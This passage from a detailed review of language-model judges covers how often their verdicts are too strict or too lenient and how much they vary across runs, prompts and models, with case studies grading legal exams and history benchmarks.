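| | Favors strict errors | Favors lenient errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | It is incomplete, or is only one of many acceptable answers | There is none, and the judge can't check the facts itself |
| **Instructions** | The answer must be complete or well reasoned as well as correct | The judge should ignore additions, or has few rules to apply |
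| **Answer** | It is true but vaguer or fuller than the reference | It is wrong but plausible |

Giving the judge a reference seems to have the largest effect. In the solar-cell study, it reduced the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B passed from 45.7% to 10.3%, and the share of correct answers that it failed from 41.1% to 16.6%. Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. No study has varied the reference, the instructions and the type of answer together, so it isn't clear how they interact. A good judge errs least on short factual answers with a sound reference, and most of its remaining errors there are likely to be strict. Whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient on long answers is much harder to predict without a sample that people have marked.

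## How much verdicts vary between runs, prompts and judges

A judge that is neither too strict nor too lenient on average can still pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. Verdicts can also change when evaluators reword the judge's prompt or switch to another model. Most measurements of these changes come from judges without reference answers, so they may not apply to factual grading with reference answers.

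### Running the same judge again

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Verdicts sometimes change between runs even at a temperature of zero, when the model should always choose the most likely word. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) suggests that this happens because providers process many users' requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in each calculation, but it does not test that explanation.

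Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a given task differed from its most common verdict. A few tasks accounted for most of this variation. On the median task, the rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on the worst task it was 56%. The rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

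These judges had no reference answers, and their task was unusually hard because both answers were good (averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10). The order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. On the three knowledge questions, the average was below 5% for both judges.

Ayyagari ran several judges ten times at a temperature of zero on two collections of open-ended requests, also without reference answers. The only judge in this table that had references is the one from Feng and colleagues, which marked 998 short factual answers right or wrong in two runs:

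| Source | Judge | Temperature | Reference answer | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | No | 13.3% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | No | 2.8% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | No | 13.9% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | No | 7.9% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | No | 4.9–5.3% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | No | 0.1–0.2% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | No | 5.2–9.7% |
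| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | Yes | 1.8% |

Yagubyan measures the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, while the other two measure the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If 10 of 50 verdicts go against the majority, the first measure gives 20% and the second gives 33%, so Yagubyan's figures would be higher on the second.

Badshah and Sajjad, who also gave their judges references, ran each judge five times at a temperature of zero on answers to TruthfulQA. The verdicts were consistent, although the explanations changed. Judges with references seem more stable, but part of the difference probably comes from the easier task, and no study covered here has run the same judge repeatedly on the same answers with and without a reference.

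The verdicts that change between runs are mostly close calls. The cheaper kind of judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on chemistry answers, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and the average probability for each of those verdicts was between 0.4 and 0.6. Its accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points.

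### Rewording the prompt

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both prompts on ten questions, with 20 runs each. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because on a nearly tied question the most common verdict in 20 runs can change by chance even if the prompt stays the same. Yagubyan did not compare separate sets of runs with the same prompt to measure how often this happens.

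The wording of the prompt can change verdicts even when the judge has a reference answer. When Badshah and Sajjad stopped asking for an explanation, the small model Mistral 7B changed 18% of its verdicts. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the long prompt produced 150 more strict errors and 81 fewer lenient ones than the minimal prompt in 12,000 verdicts. That would lower the average score on identical answers by 231 / 12,000, or 1.9 points, although the two prompts differed in their rules as well as their wording.

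### Replacing the judge

Yagubyan's two judges agreed in their most common verdict on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, kappa 0.51). With so few tasks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 58% and 88%. In three of the seven disagreements, one judge declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

Even a new version of the same judge can rank the same models in a different order. Ayyagari's judges ranked ten models, which makes 45 pairs. On one collection, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 pairs, and replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sonnet 4.6 reversed about 13. Some of these reversals may have come from a length limit that cut off the longer answers, because judges may penalize truncated answers differently.

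A newer judge is not necessarily better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable improvement from one release of the MiniMax M2 series to the next. A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one that records human preferences and twentieth on one with objectively correct answers.

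Judges have less room to differ when they have reference answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges scored answers known to be correct. They gave 4 or 5 points out of 5 in 73.3% of cases without a reference answer and in 97.5% with one. Strong and weak judges can still differ widely. On the solar-cell questions of Han and colleagues, the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5 imply an average score of about 20%, while Qwen3-14B gave 25.2%, although both had the references.

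### What repeated runs can fix

The simplest remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority. Averaged over all tasks in Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs, and 95% took eleven. The 14 most stable tasks needed three runs to reach 95%, while the other 15 tasks needed fifteen runs to reach 90%.

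Not every judge needs eleven runs. With the right-or-wrong judge of Feng and colleagues, only 1.8% of verdicts changed between two runs, so at least 98% of the time a single run should match the verdict that judge gives most often.

A stable majority can also be wrong, because repeated runs reduce random error but not systematic error. Suppose a judge passes a correct answer, which should score 1, with probability p. Its average mark over R runs has a variance of p(1 − p) / R, which shrinks as R grows. But the average approaches p, so a systematic error of 1 − p remains after any number of runs.

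For example, suppose a judge has the outdated reference answer "Cleveland" and marks the correct answer, "Columbus", as right in 30% of runs. A majority vote over eleven runs has only an 8% chance of marking it right, so repetition makes the judge more consistent but less accurate on this answer.

Norman and colleagues found this combination of consistency and bias in real judges. They showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders, at a temperature of zero, and repeated the test with 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of those 16, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21, at 0.192 on a scale where 0 means the order has no effect and 0.5 means it decides everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A judge that grades one answer against a reference can't have this bias, but it can make other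 errors just as consistently, such as failing every date that gives only the year.

Yang and colleagues found that repeating a judgment helps little when errors are systematic. On a test designed to mislead judges, the small model Qwen3-1.7B chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes raised this to only 48.2%. Errors in repeated Qwen3 votes on this test had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula for correlated judges, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04 independent votes.

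### When a panel of different judges helps

Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, so a panel of different models can remove mistakes that only one judge makes. In an example from *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), both the reference and the candidate answer named Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. Mistral 7B marked the answer wrong on the grounds that Müller was the chancellor. A second judge that compared only the names would have marked it correct.

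DAFE, later renamed CLEV, uses this kind of disagreement as a signal. Two judges mark every answer with the reference in front of them, and a third judge marks only the answers on which they disagree. The first two were Llama-3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and GPT-3.5 was the third. These are the kappas between each judge and the majority of three human graders, for answers by Llama-3.1 70B to four sets of general-knowledge questions:

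| Question set | Llama-3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | Two judges and an arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.888 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.911 |
| HotpotQA | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.953 |
| Natural Questions | 0.833 | 0.738 | 0.793 | 0.927 |
| TriviaQA | 0.547 | 0.299 | 0.439 | 0.684 |

The three judges combined did better than any one of them on every set. Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts as three full votes, because the third can't change the majority once two agree. If the first two disagree on 20.3% of answers, the highest rate on TriviaQA, each answer takes an average of about 2.2 calls instead of 3. On FreshQA, where answers change over time, they disagreed on up to 44.3%.

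Arbitration can't correct an answer that the first two judges both get wrong, and the judges here were old models with noticeably different weaknesses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine stronger models classified short texts without references. The panel was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of items in three datasets, and the best single judge on 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Evaluators don't always know in advance which judge is best, and the average judge was right on only 67.5% of the first dataset, so a panel gives some protection against choosing a poor one. But agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks, since about 9% of the unanimous verdicts on the first dataset were wrong.

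The AI company Scale reports that combining three judges with differently worded prompts cut the variance of its results by at least half. The results had previously shifted by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, but the company gives few details of the tests.

### How large the effect is on 200 questions

Suppose that a test has 200 questions in one field and a model answers 60% of them correctly. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error from this sampling is

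√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

Now suppose that each verdict independently has a 2% chance of flipping. On average, four verdicts flip, and some of the flips cancel out. The standard error from flipping is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = 0.0099, or about 1 point

The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is at most √(3.5² + 1.0²), or 3.6 points. Running the judge eleven times would reduce the error from flipped verdicts from 1.0 to 0.3 points, but the total only to 3.5. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the total to 2.5. If the flips all came from eight close calls, each equally likely to get either verdict, they would contribute 0.7 points instead of 1.0.

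In Ayyagari's rankings, the limited number of prompts also caused more uncertainty than the judge's run-to-run variation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on one collection, the limited number of prompts alone left the order uncertain for 6 of the 9 pairs of models ranked next to each other, and adding run-to-run variation left the count at 6. One run is usually enough for a single score or for comparing two models that are 15 points apart.

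Flipping matters more in close comparisons, because two models that answer the same questions share much of the sampling error. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, one model is right on 12 that the other misses and wrong on 8 that the other gets right. The gap is 2 points, with a sampling error of 2.2 points and a flipping error of 1.4. If a developer only wants to know which version does better on these 200 questions, the flipping error is the only uncertainty, so repeated runs are worthwhile. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran its judge ten times on samples of 200 answers. The 95% confidence interval for factual correctness was only 0.009 wide, but that was about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models.

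In a field with 25 questions, one flipped verdict moves the score by 4 points. The error from flipped verdicts is 2.8 points and the sampling error is 9.8, so repeated runs would make the score more repeatable but still very imprecise.

Adding runs or questions doesn't remove the effect of a changed judge. With 2,000 questions, the sampling error falls to 1.1 points and the flipping error to 0.3, but a new version of the judge that is 2 points stricter would still lower the score by 2 points. To compare new scores with old ones, evaluators therefore have to keep the old judge or have the new one regrade the old answers.

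## Law: short legal facts and long legal answers

Replacing one judge with another can move a model's score by a few points, but lawyers who mark the same long answer can differ by much more. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exam scripts with the sample solution in front of them. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass.

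Lawyers rarely disagree about short legal facts, such as a fee or a filing deadline. The exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, requires both short and long answers. Candidates answer 50 single-choice questions and then write a judgment on a case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam. A simple program could grade the single-choice answers by checking their letters. The written judgments needed a language model to grade them, and its marks were very different from those of the official examiners.

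### Questions with one checkable answer

Under the Polish rules that Karp and colleagues gave their models, the fee for an appeal about a construction contract is 10,000 złoty if the notice appeared in the national bulletin and 20,000 if it appeared in the European Union's Official Journal. A language model given the correct amount as its reference can grade such an answer as easily as it can grade a date of birth.

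The researchers also had models find such facts in 101 real cases, including filing dates, fees and whether the other companies had received notice of the appeal. GPT-4.1 answered 98.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on average, but some of these were easy to get right by always giving the same answer. Only about 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that called every appeal timely would have been right about 96% of the time.

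Two German benchmarks contain short questions alongside long ones. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) asks models to recite 200 provisions from memory. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) includes 531 short questions about legal principles, each with a yes-or-no decision. Twelve models got between 69% and 83% of these decisions right. Occasionally a model reached the right decision through faulty reasoning, which comparing only the decisions would miss.

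None of these studies tests a model judge on whether a case exists or which court decided it. These questions resemble the short factual ones that model judges with references already grade well, so the main risk is probably a wrong or outdated reference. Tax references are especially likely to become outdated because legislators amend tax law so often. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built the test in *SteuerLLM* from German university tax exams and favored recent ones to reflect current law.

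Checking whether a case exists is harder when a long answer cites it in passing and the reference solution doesn't mention it. Searching a legal database would be more reliable than relying on the judge model's memory.

### Why one reference solution is not enough

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses an exam case about a man who feeds pigeons. A city council banned feeding them at a meeting whose agenda didn't mention the ban. The man carried on, the city ordered him to stop, and he sued. Students must assess his chances by working through a series of legal questions, and their answer to one can decide whether they need to ask the next.

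In exams that control access to a profession, German law forbids examiners to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Nagl traces this rule to decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court in 1991. Examiners may still give a weakly argued solution fewer points than a strong one. They also must not count the same error twice. If a candidate makes a mistake early on, the examiner has to assess the later steps in light of it, though new mistakes still count.

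A single reference solution covers only one of the possible lines of argument. Suppose students can defend either answer on whether the missing agenda item makes the pigeon ban void, and the reference treats the ban as valid. The reference gives 4 points for that question and 6 for whether the order against the man was lawful under the ban. A student who finds the ban void may never reach the second question. A judge that follows the reference would then give that student at most 4 points out of 10, and fewer if it also marks the first conclusion wrong.

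Scoring that student out of 4 would create a different problem, because a shorter piece of work could then earn full marks. Nagl uses the same numbers in a more abstract example to show that somebody has to decide how many points each route is worth. A judge can't work out those points from a reference that contains only one route.

The German rule applies to examiners, but developers who test AI models face the same problem. If the judge fails a defensible solution, the tested model looks less capable than it is. Nobody knows how often this happens. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested a judge of legal answers on alternative defensible solutions, or on solutions with an early error and consistent later steps.

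### Two German exams and 27 models

Al Zubaer and colleagues had 27 models grade student scripts on the pigeon case, which belongs to public law, and on a criminal law case. Each model graded the scripts with minimal instructions, with a rubric that assigns points to each part of the answer, with the instructor's sample solution, and with both. These are the quadratic weighted kappas (QWK) between five of the models and the human grades:

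| Model and subject | Neither | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2, public law | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
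| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1, public law | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1, criminal law | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 did best in both subjects, with 0.91 in public law and 0.60 in criminal law. It would be easy to conclude that criminal law is harder to grade, but the two sets of scripts differ in almost every other way too:

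| | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Student scripts | 16 | 71 |
| Exam conditions | Five hours, with law books only | Take-home, over several months, with any research materials |
| Average length | 1,481 words | 6,573 words |
| Human graders | The instructor who set the exam | Research assistants |
| Author of the rubric | The same instructor | Another legal expert, afterwards |
| Agreement between human graders (QWK) | 0.91 | Not reported |

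The last row, which matters most, shows that GPT-5 agreed with the public law instructor about as well as human assistants with the rubric did. Criminal law has no such comparison, so 0.60 could be close to what people achieve or well below it. The public law result is imprecise because it comes from only 16 scripts. Random grades for those scripts gave an average QWK of 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs. Al Zubaer and colleagues call the public law result preliminary and attribute the gap mainly to the exam formats.

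Because QWK is based on squared differences, we can also translate it into grade points. If the model's grades have the same average as the human ones and the same standard deviation, σ, the typical difference (the root mean square) is

σ√(2(1 − QWK))

The human grades have a standard deviation of 3.9 points in public law and 3.6 in criminal law, so GPT-5's grades typically differ from them by about 1.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. A 1.7-point difference is enough to turn a pass into a fail for many students near the pass mark of 4.

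The published errors show that a model can have a high QWK and still make large mistakes. When GPT-5 had both the rubric and the solution, a third of its public law grades were off by at least 2 points, with about 27% too high and 6% too low. In criminal law, 58% were off by at least 2 points, split about evenly between too high and too low.

### Judges compared with panels of lawyers

In *BenGER*, Nagl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini as a judge of complete case solutions. The judge receives the case, a reference solution and the candidate answer. It scores the answer on ten general criteria, such as whether it identifies the legal issues and applies the law to the facts. To check the judge, the researchers chose three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by a person without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model alone. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions blind.

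The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' scores and were neither higher nor lower overall. On individual solutions, the judge was off by an average of 2.7 points on the 18-point scale. Its pass/fail decisions agreed with the reviewers' with a kappa of 0.60.

The reviewers' own reliability was only 0.63, but that describes a single reviewer, and the average of several is steadier. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

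kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three reviewers this gives 0.84, the same as the researchers' figure. Another reviewer of the same quality would correlate with that average at roughly √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73. The judge therefore did about as well as a fourth reviewer would have.

The judge did less well on solutions written by models, where the correlation was 0.64, than on solutions written by people, where it was 0.76. The researchers also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. It did well enough to replace three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones.

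This is worrying because benchmarks mostly use judges to grade answers written by models. But there were only 15 model-written solutions, and in a sample that small, a correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. All six judges also did worse on the replacement test when the solutions were model-written, but they graded the same solutions and were compared with the same reviewers, so their results are far from independent.

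The judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results that a solution reached by a different route from the reference. German examiners must treat such solutions with particular care. The judge doesn't seem to reward mere resemblance to the reference, though, because it scored solutions that shared a lot of wording with the reference lower than the reviewers did.

The scores in *GPBAM* are harder to interpret. Across 32 models, scores correlated at 0.94 with how closely the statutes a model cited matched those in the reference solutions. This could reflect the quality of the answers, their resemblance to the references, or both, since a good lawyer also finds the right statutes. The three judges gave the reference solutions 100 points and solutions to the wrong case 0, so they can evidently recognize the extremes. Telling a defensible alternative from a mistake is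 harder.

Nagl also reports on LEXam, a benchmark drawn from 340 Swiss law exams. Its judge passed the same kind of replacement test against three experts, whose grades agreed with one another at a QWK of only 0.49. The test compares the judge with each expert, so it is easier to pass when the experts disagree. A pass means that replacing one of these experts with the judge would lose little, but it doesn't show that the judge or the expert gives the right grade.

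### When the examiners split

An average can also hide a disagreement between two reasonable ways of grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers about partnerships and companies. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

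The examiners disagreed most over three answers to one question. Each answer reached the right conclusion but didn't cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the decisive exception for people who act in good faith. Under the grading regulation, a right conclusion earns 0 to 1 points out of 10 with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. It doesn't cover missing citations. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two gave between 6 and 8.

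On these three answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged at least 5 points, which puts them in or near the majority's range. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so no judge reproduced the minority reading.

The three judges that the researchers studied most closely gave the three disputed answers between 5.5 and 7 points, mostly a little less than the two generous examiners did, so they only roughly sided with the majority. Over all 15 answers, they agreed with one another much better than the examiners did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.77, and the examiners' was 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners.

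The judges therefore looked more consistent mainly because none of them shared the strict examiner's view. Without the reference answer, their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. So a reference can make judges agree with one another without making them better at recognizing a second defensible view. Evaluators who choose the judge that agrees best with a panel will tend to choose one that follows the majority.

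This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from three answers and one dissenting examiner. The examiners also disagreed about how to grade the same answer. As Nagl points out, the study doesn't show how judges treat a candidate who takes a different legal route.

### High marks for failed judgments

For the written part of the Polish exam, Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o grade three judgments, each written by a different model, using criteria from the examining committee's documents. GPT-4o could award up to 30 points for the use of legal provisions, 30 for reasoning from the facts, 20 for the construction of the judgment and 20 for wording and style. The official committee marked the same three judgments.

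According to Nagl, the model judge gave the three judgments between 85 and 90 points, even though it had the correct legal analysis. The committee gave them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Style alone can't explain the high marks, because a total of 85 must include at least 45 of the 60 points for the law and the facts, even if the judge awarded all 40 points for construction, wording and style. The judge also hardly distinguished between the judgments, giving marks within a range of 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee.

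Part of the problem may be how the grading model added up points. An examiner can fail a judgment for one fatal error, however good the rest is, but adding up points doesn't do this unless the criteria include such a rule. Nagl recommends defining fatal errors in advance, though nobody has tested whether that would have caught the ones in Poland.

GPT-4o is an old model, and three judgments are too few to estimate an error rate. GPT-4o was too strict in *Beyond Case Law*, the study of fire-safety regulations, so the Polish result doesn't mean it is always lenient when grading legal answers.

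### What a rubric adds

An instance-specific rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for one question. In a review of research up to October 2026, Nagl concludes that these rubrics raise agreement between model judges and human graders of legal answers more than anything else does. The best direct evidence is in *GradeLegal*, where the rubric alone helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution alone in both subjects. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that the sample solution shows what a good answer contains but not how many points each part is worth.

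Nagl also cites a study of 205 scripts from four American law school exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Rubrics seem to help human graders too. In the German public law exam, the spread between human graders was 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one, although the two groups of graders were different.

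There are several exceptions. In *GradeLegal*, GPT-5.1 graded worse with any extra material than with none. The sample solution helped more than the rubric for GPT-5.2 in criminal law and for GPT-4.1 in public law. The *BenGER* judge had a reference solution and general criteria but no rubric for each case, and it did about as well as a human reviewer.

Comparing answers in pairs can also work better than scoring them. In another study that Nagl reviews, practicing attorneys judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. For GPT-5.4, the correlations were 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with rubric scores. However, the three levels differed in every respect at once, which real answers seldom do. A comparison also shows only which answer is better, not whether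 either should pass.

A rubric doesn't automatically allow for several solutions either. Wind and colleagues split each reference solution for their tax exams into separate statements, assign points to each, and have a judge check whether the answer contains them. An incomplete answer can then earn partial credit, but an answer that takes another defensible route can still lose points for omitting statements it doesn't need.

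Nagl therefore recommends that rubrics give credit for arguments instead of results and include separate routes for known alternatives. An examiner would deal with any unforeseen route. Writing such rubrics takes a lot of work. In one Chinese benchmark, experts spent about three hours on each question and its rubric. Nagl builds rubric-based judges and acknowledges that this may have biased the review in their favor.

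### What a judge can do in law today

A language model judge is probably about as reliable on short legal facts as on other short facts, provided the reference is correct and current. Evaluators should record the date and jurisdiction for which each reference holds.

For long answers, the evidence is better for ranking models than for grading individual answers. In *BenGER*, five other judges' rankings of 12 models correlated with the main judge's ranking at 0.92 to 0.97. Judges can share mistakes, so a comparison with people is more convincing. Nagl cites a study of German court press releases in which a judge's ranking of ten systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.94. But a judge that gave every answer three points too many would still rank the systems perfectly, and it would pass answers that should fail.

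Nagl considers model judges suitable for feedback on practice exams, as long as students know that the grade is uncertain, and for benchmarks in which legal experts have written the rubrics and checked the judge. A model judge could also serve as a second reader and flag scripts for review. When researchers reviewed the largest disagreements in the American exams, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. No study supports letting a model judge alone decide a student's grade, and German examiners must read and assess every script themselves.

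## History: dates and names, and contested interpretation

History, like law, has short questions with one answer and long ones with several defensible answers. No court has ruled on how to mark the alternatives in history, so the makers of each test set their own rules. Even the short questions need care, because a date depends on the calendar used and people hold different offices at different times.

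### What a reference can settle

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProHist-Bench, a test about the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. One question asks for the meaning of *zhujuan*, or "vermilion script". An answer earns points for explaining that clerks copied each candidate's paper in red ink and that this was meant to prevent favoritism and corruption among the examiners. A judge can check for those two facts without knowing anything about imperial China.

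A reference can also settle who held an office, as long as the question specifies the date. Mistral 7B called Hermann Müller the chancellor, but he was foreign minister when he signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and did not become chancellor until 1920.

Differences between calendars can make dates hard to grade. George Washington was born on February 22, 1732, by the modern calendar, but on February 11, 1731, by the one then used in Virginia. If the reference gives only one of these dates, a judge that simply compares dates will mark the other wrong in both day and year. Chinese sources count years from the start of an emperor's reign. The Qianlong era began in 1736, so its 46th year was 1736 + 45 = 1781. A sample question in ProHist-Bench gives this year as 1749, which was the 14th. The error probably does little harm there because the question also gives the reign year, but it would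 matter more in a reference answer.

### Where a reference misleads

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 contested events, mostly from the 20th and 21st centuries. Each event has a factual reference and a revisionist one, a distorted account promoted by a government or political movement. In the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for example, a Soviet waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals, but officials kept silent or called it a small industrial accident.

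One model, asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, described a burst dam that killed hundreds of people. A grader can easily catch this invention with the reference answer, but the reference is less help when a label mentions only an industrial accident. Giving just the year of somebody's birth is vague but harmless, whereas a vague label here is close to the official cover story. The prompt didn't name the disaster either, so a model could have described a different real accident and still failed.

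Ortu and colleagues give their judges rules for disputed causes and uncertain numbers. If scholars debate why something happened, the judge should accept any plausible explanation that doesn't support the revisionist account or excuse the perpetrators. It should also accept a death toll higher than the reference gives, and penalize only figures that play down the event. These rules make sense for detecting denial, but a response that doubled the true death toll could pass, so a "factual" verdict doesn't mean the numbers are right.

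The references can also conflict with the questions. One event is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual reference dates the revolution to 1968.

### How ProHist-Bench grades an answer

ProHist-Bench has 400 questions in four tasks. Ninety ask what a term means, 150 ask for facts, such as how inspectors in the Qing dynasty prevented cheating, and 120 require comparison or argument from evidence. The other 40 ask the model to write an essay as an exam candidate under a particular emperor. The essay must follow the literary form of the time and avoid taboo characters, such as those in emperors' names.

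Historians wrote the questions and reference answers from 125 sources, and a second historian reviewed each question. They also wrote a rubric for every question, with 27 criteria on average. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the score:

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

An answer earns 3 points for a fact, 4 for a conclusion supported by evidence, and 5 for an account of scholars' differing views. It loses 5 points for an invented source and 3 for a wrongly converted Chinese date.

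This method lets a judge grade an answer about a scholarly dispute without deciding who is right. One question asks what scholars have proposed about the examinations and the social changes between the Tang and Song dynasties. An answer earns 5 points for reporting that Naito Konan, in the early 20th century, argued that the examination system changed fundamentally in that period. But a good answer that discusses other historians instead loses those points, and the makers discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria. For both reasons, ProHist-Bench mostly tests whether models know the established interpretations.

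All 18 models scored below 30% on the first three tasks. These scores depend heavily on how many of the expected points an answer mentions, so they don't mean that 70% of what the models wrote was false. The judge found that Gemini 3 Pro met 26% of the criteria for organizing facts, but its penalty rate was at most 5% in any category. A prompt that told models to cover what, why, when, who, where and how doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 13% to 26% without adding to its knowledge of history. The judge may also miss some errors, because it has to rely on its own knowledge to recognize an invented source.

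Comparing the wording with the reference would be much worse. Llama 4 Scout scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (72.7 against 71.5), but lower on the rubrics (2.7% against 11.1%).

To choose a judge, Gao and colleagues had historians and six models apply the rubrics to 50 answers. DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the historians, with an average correlation of 0.77. If the correlation is calculated over whole answers, a sample of 50 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.63 to 0.86. A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the historians. Without a figure for how well the historians agreed with one another, we can't tell whether 0.77 is close to the best possible.

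DeepSeek-R1 is also one of the ranked models. It scored 26.9%, close to the leaders, so even a small bias toward its own answers could have changed its rank.

### Historians with and without books

About 20 history professors and PhD students also took the test, either from memory or with books. These are their scores and those of the two models with the highest averages in the comparison, in percent:

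| Task | Historians from memory | Historians with books | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | 35.0 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Facts | 22.0 | 52.0 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| Reasoning | 31.0 | 56.0 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| Average | 29.3 | 60.7 | 34.2 | 34.0 |

The models outperformed historians working from memory most clearly on factual questions. On the interpretive task, Qwen did slightly better than those historians and Gemini slightly worse. Historians with books did far better than either model on every task.

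Gao and colleagues write that the best models are competitive at reasoning but that, on terms and facts, they lag far behind historians who had books. The table only partly supports this. The better of the two models trailed those historians by 38 points on terms but by only 12 on facts, less than its 22-point gap on reasoning.

Even with books, the historians earned only 61% of the points. They may have made mistakes, but they may also have left out true details that happened to be on the rubric. A score of 34% is therefore better compared with their 61% than with 100%.

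### Judges of revisionism

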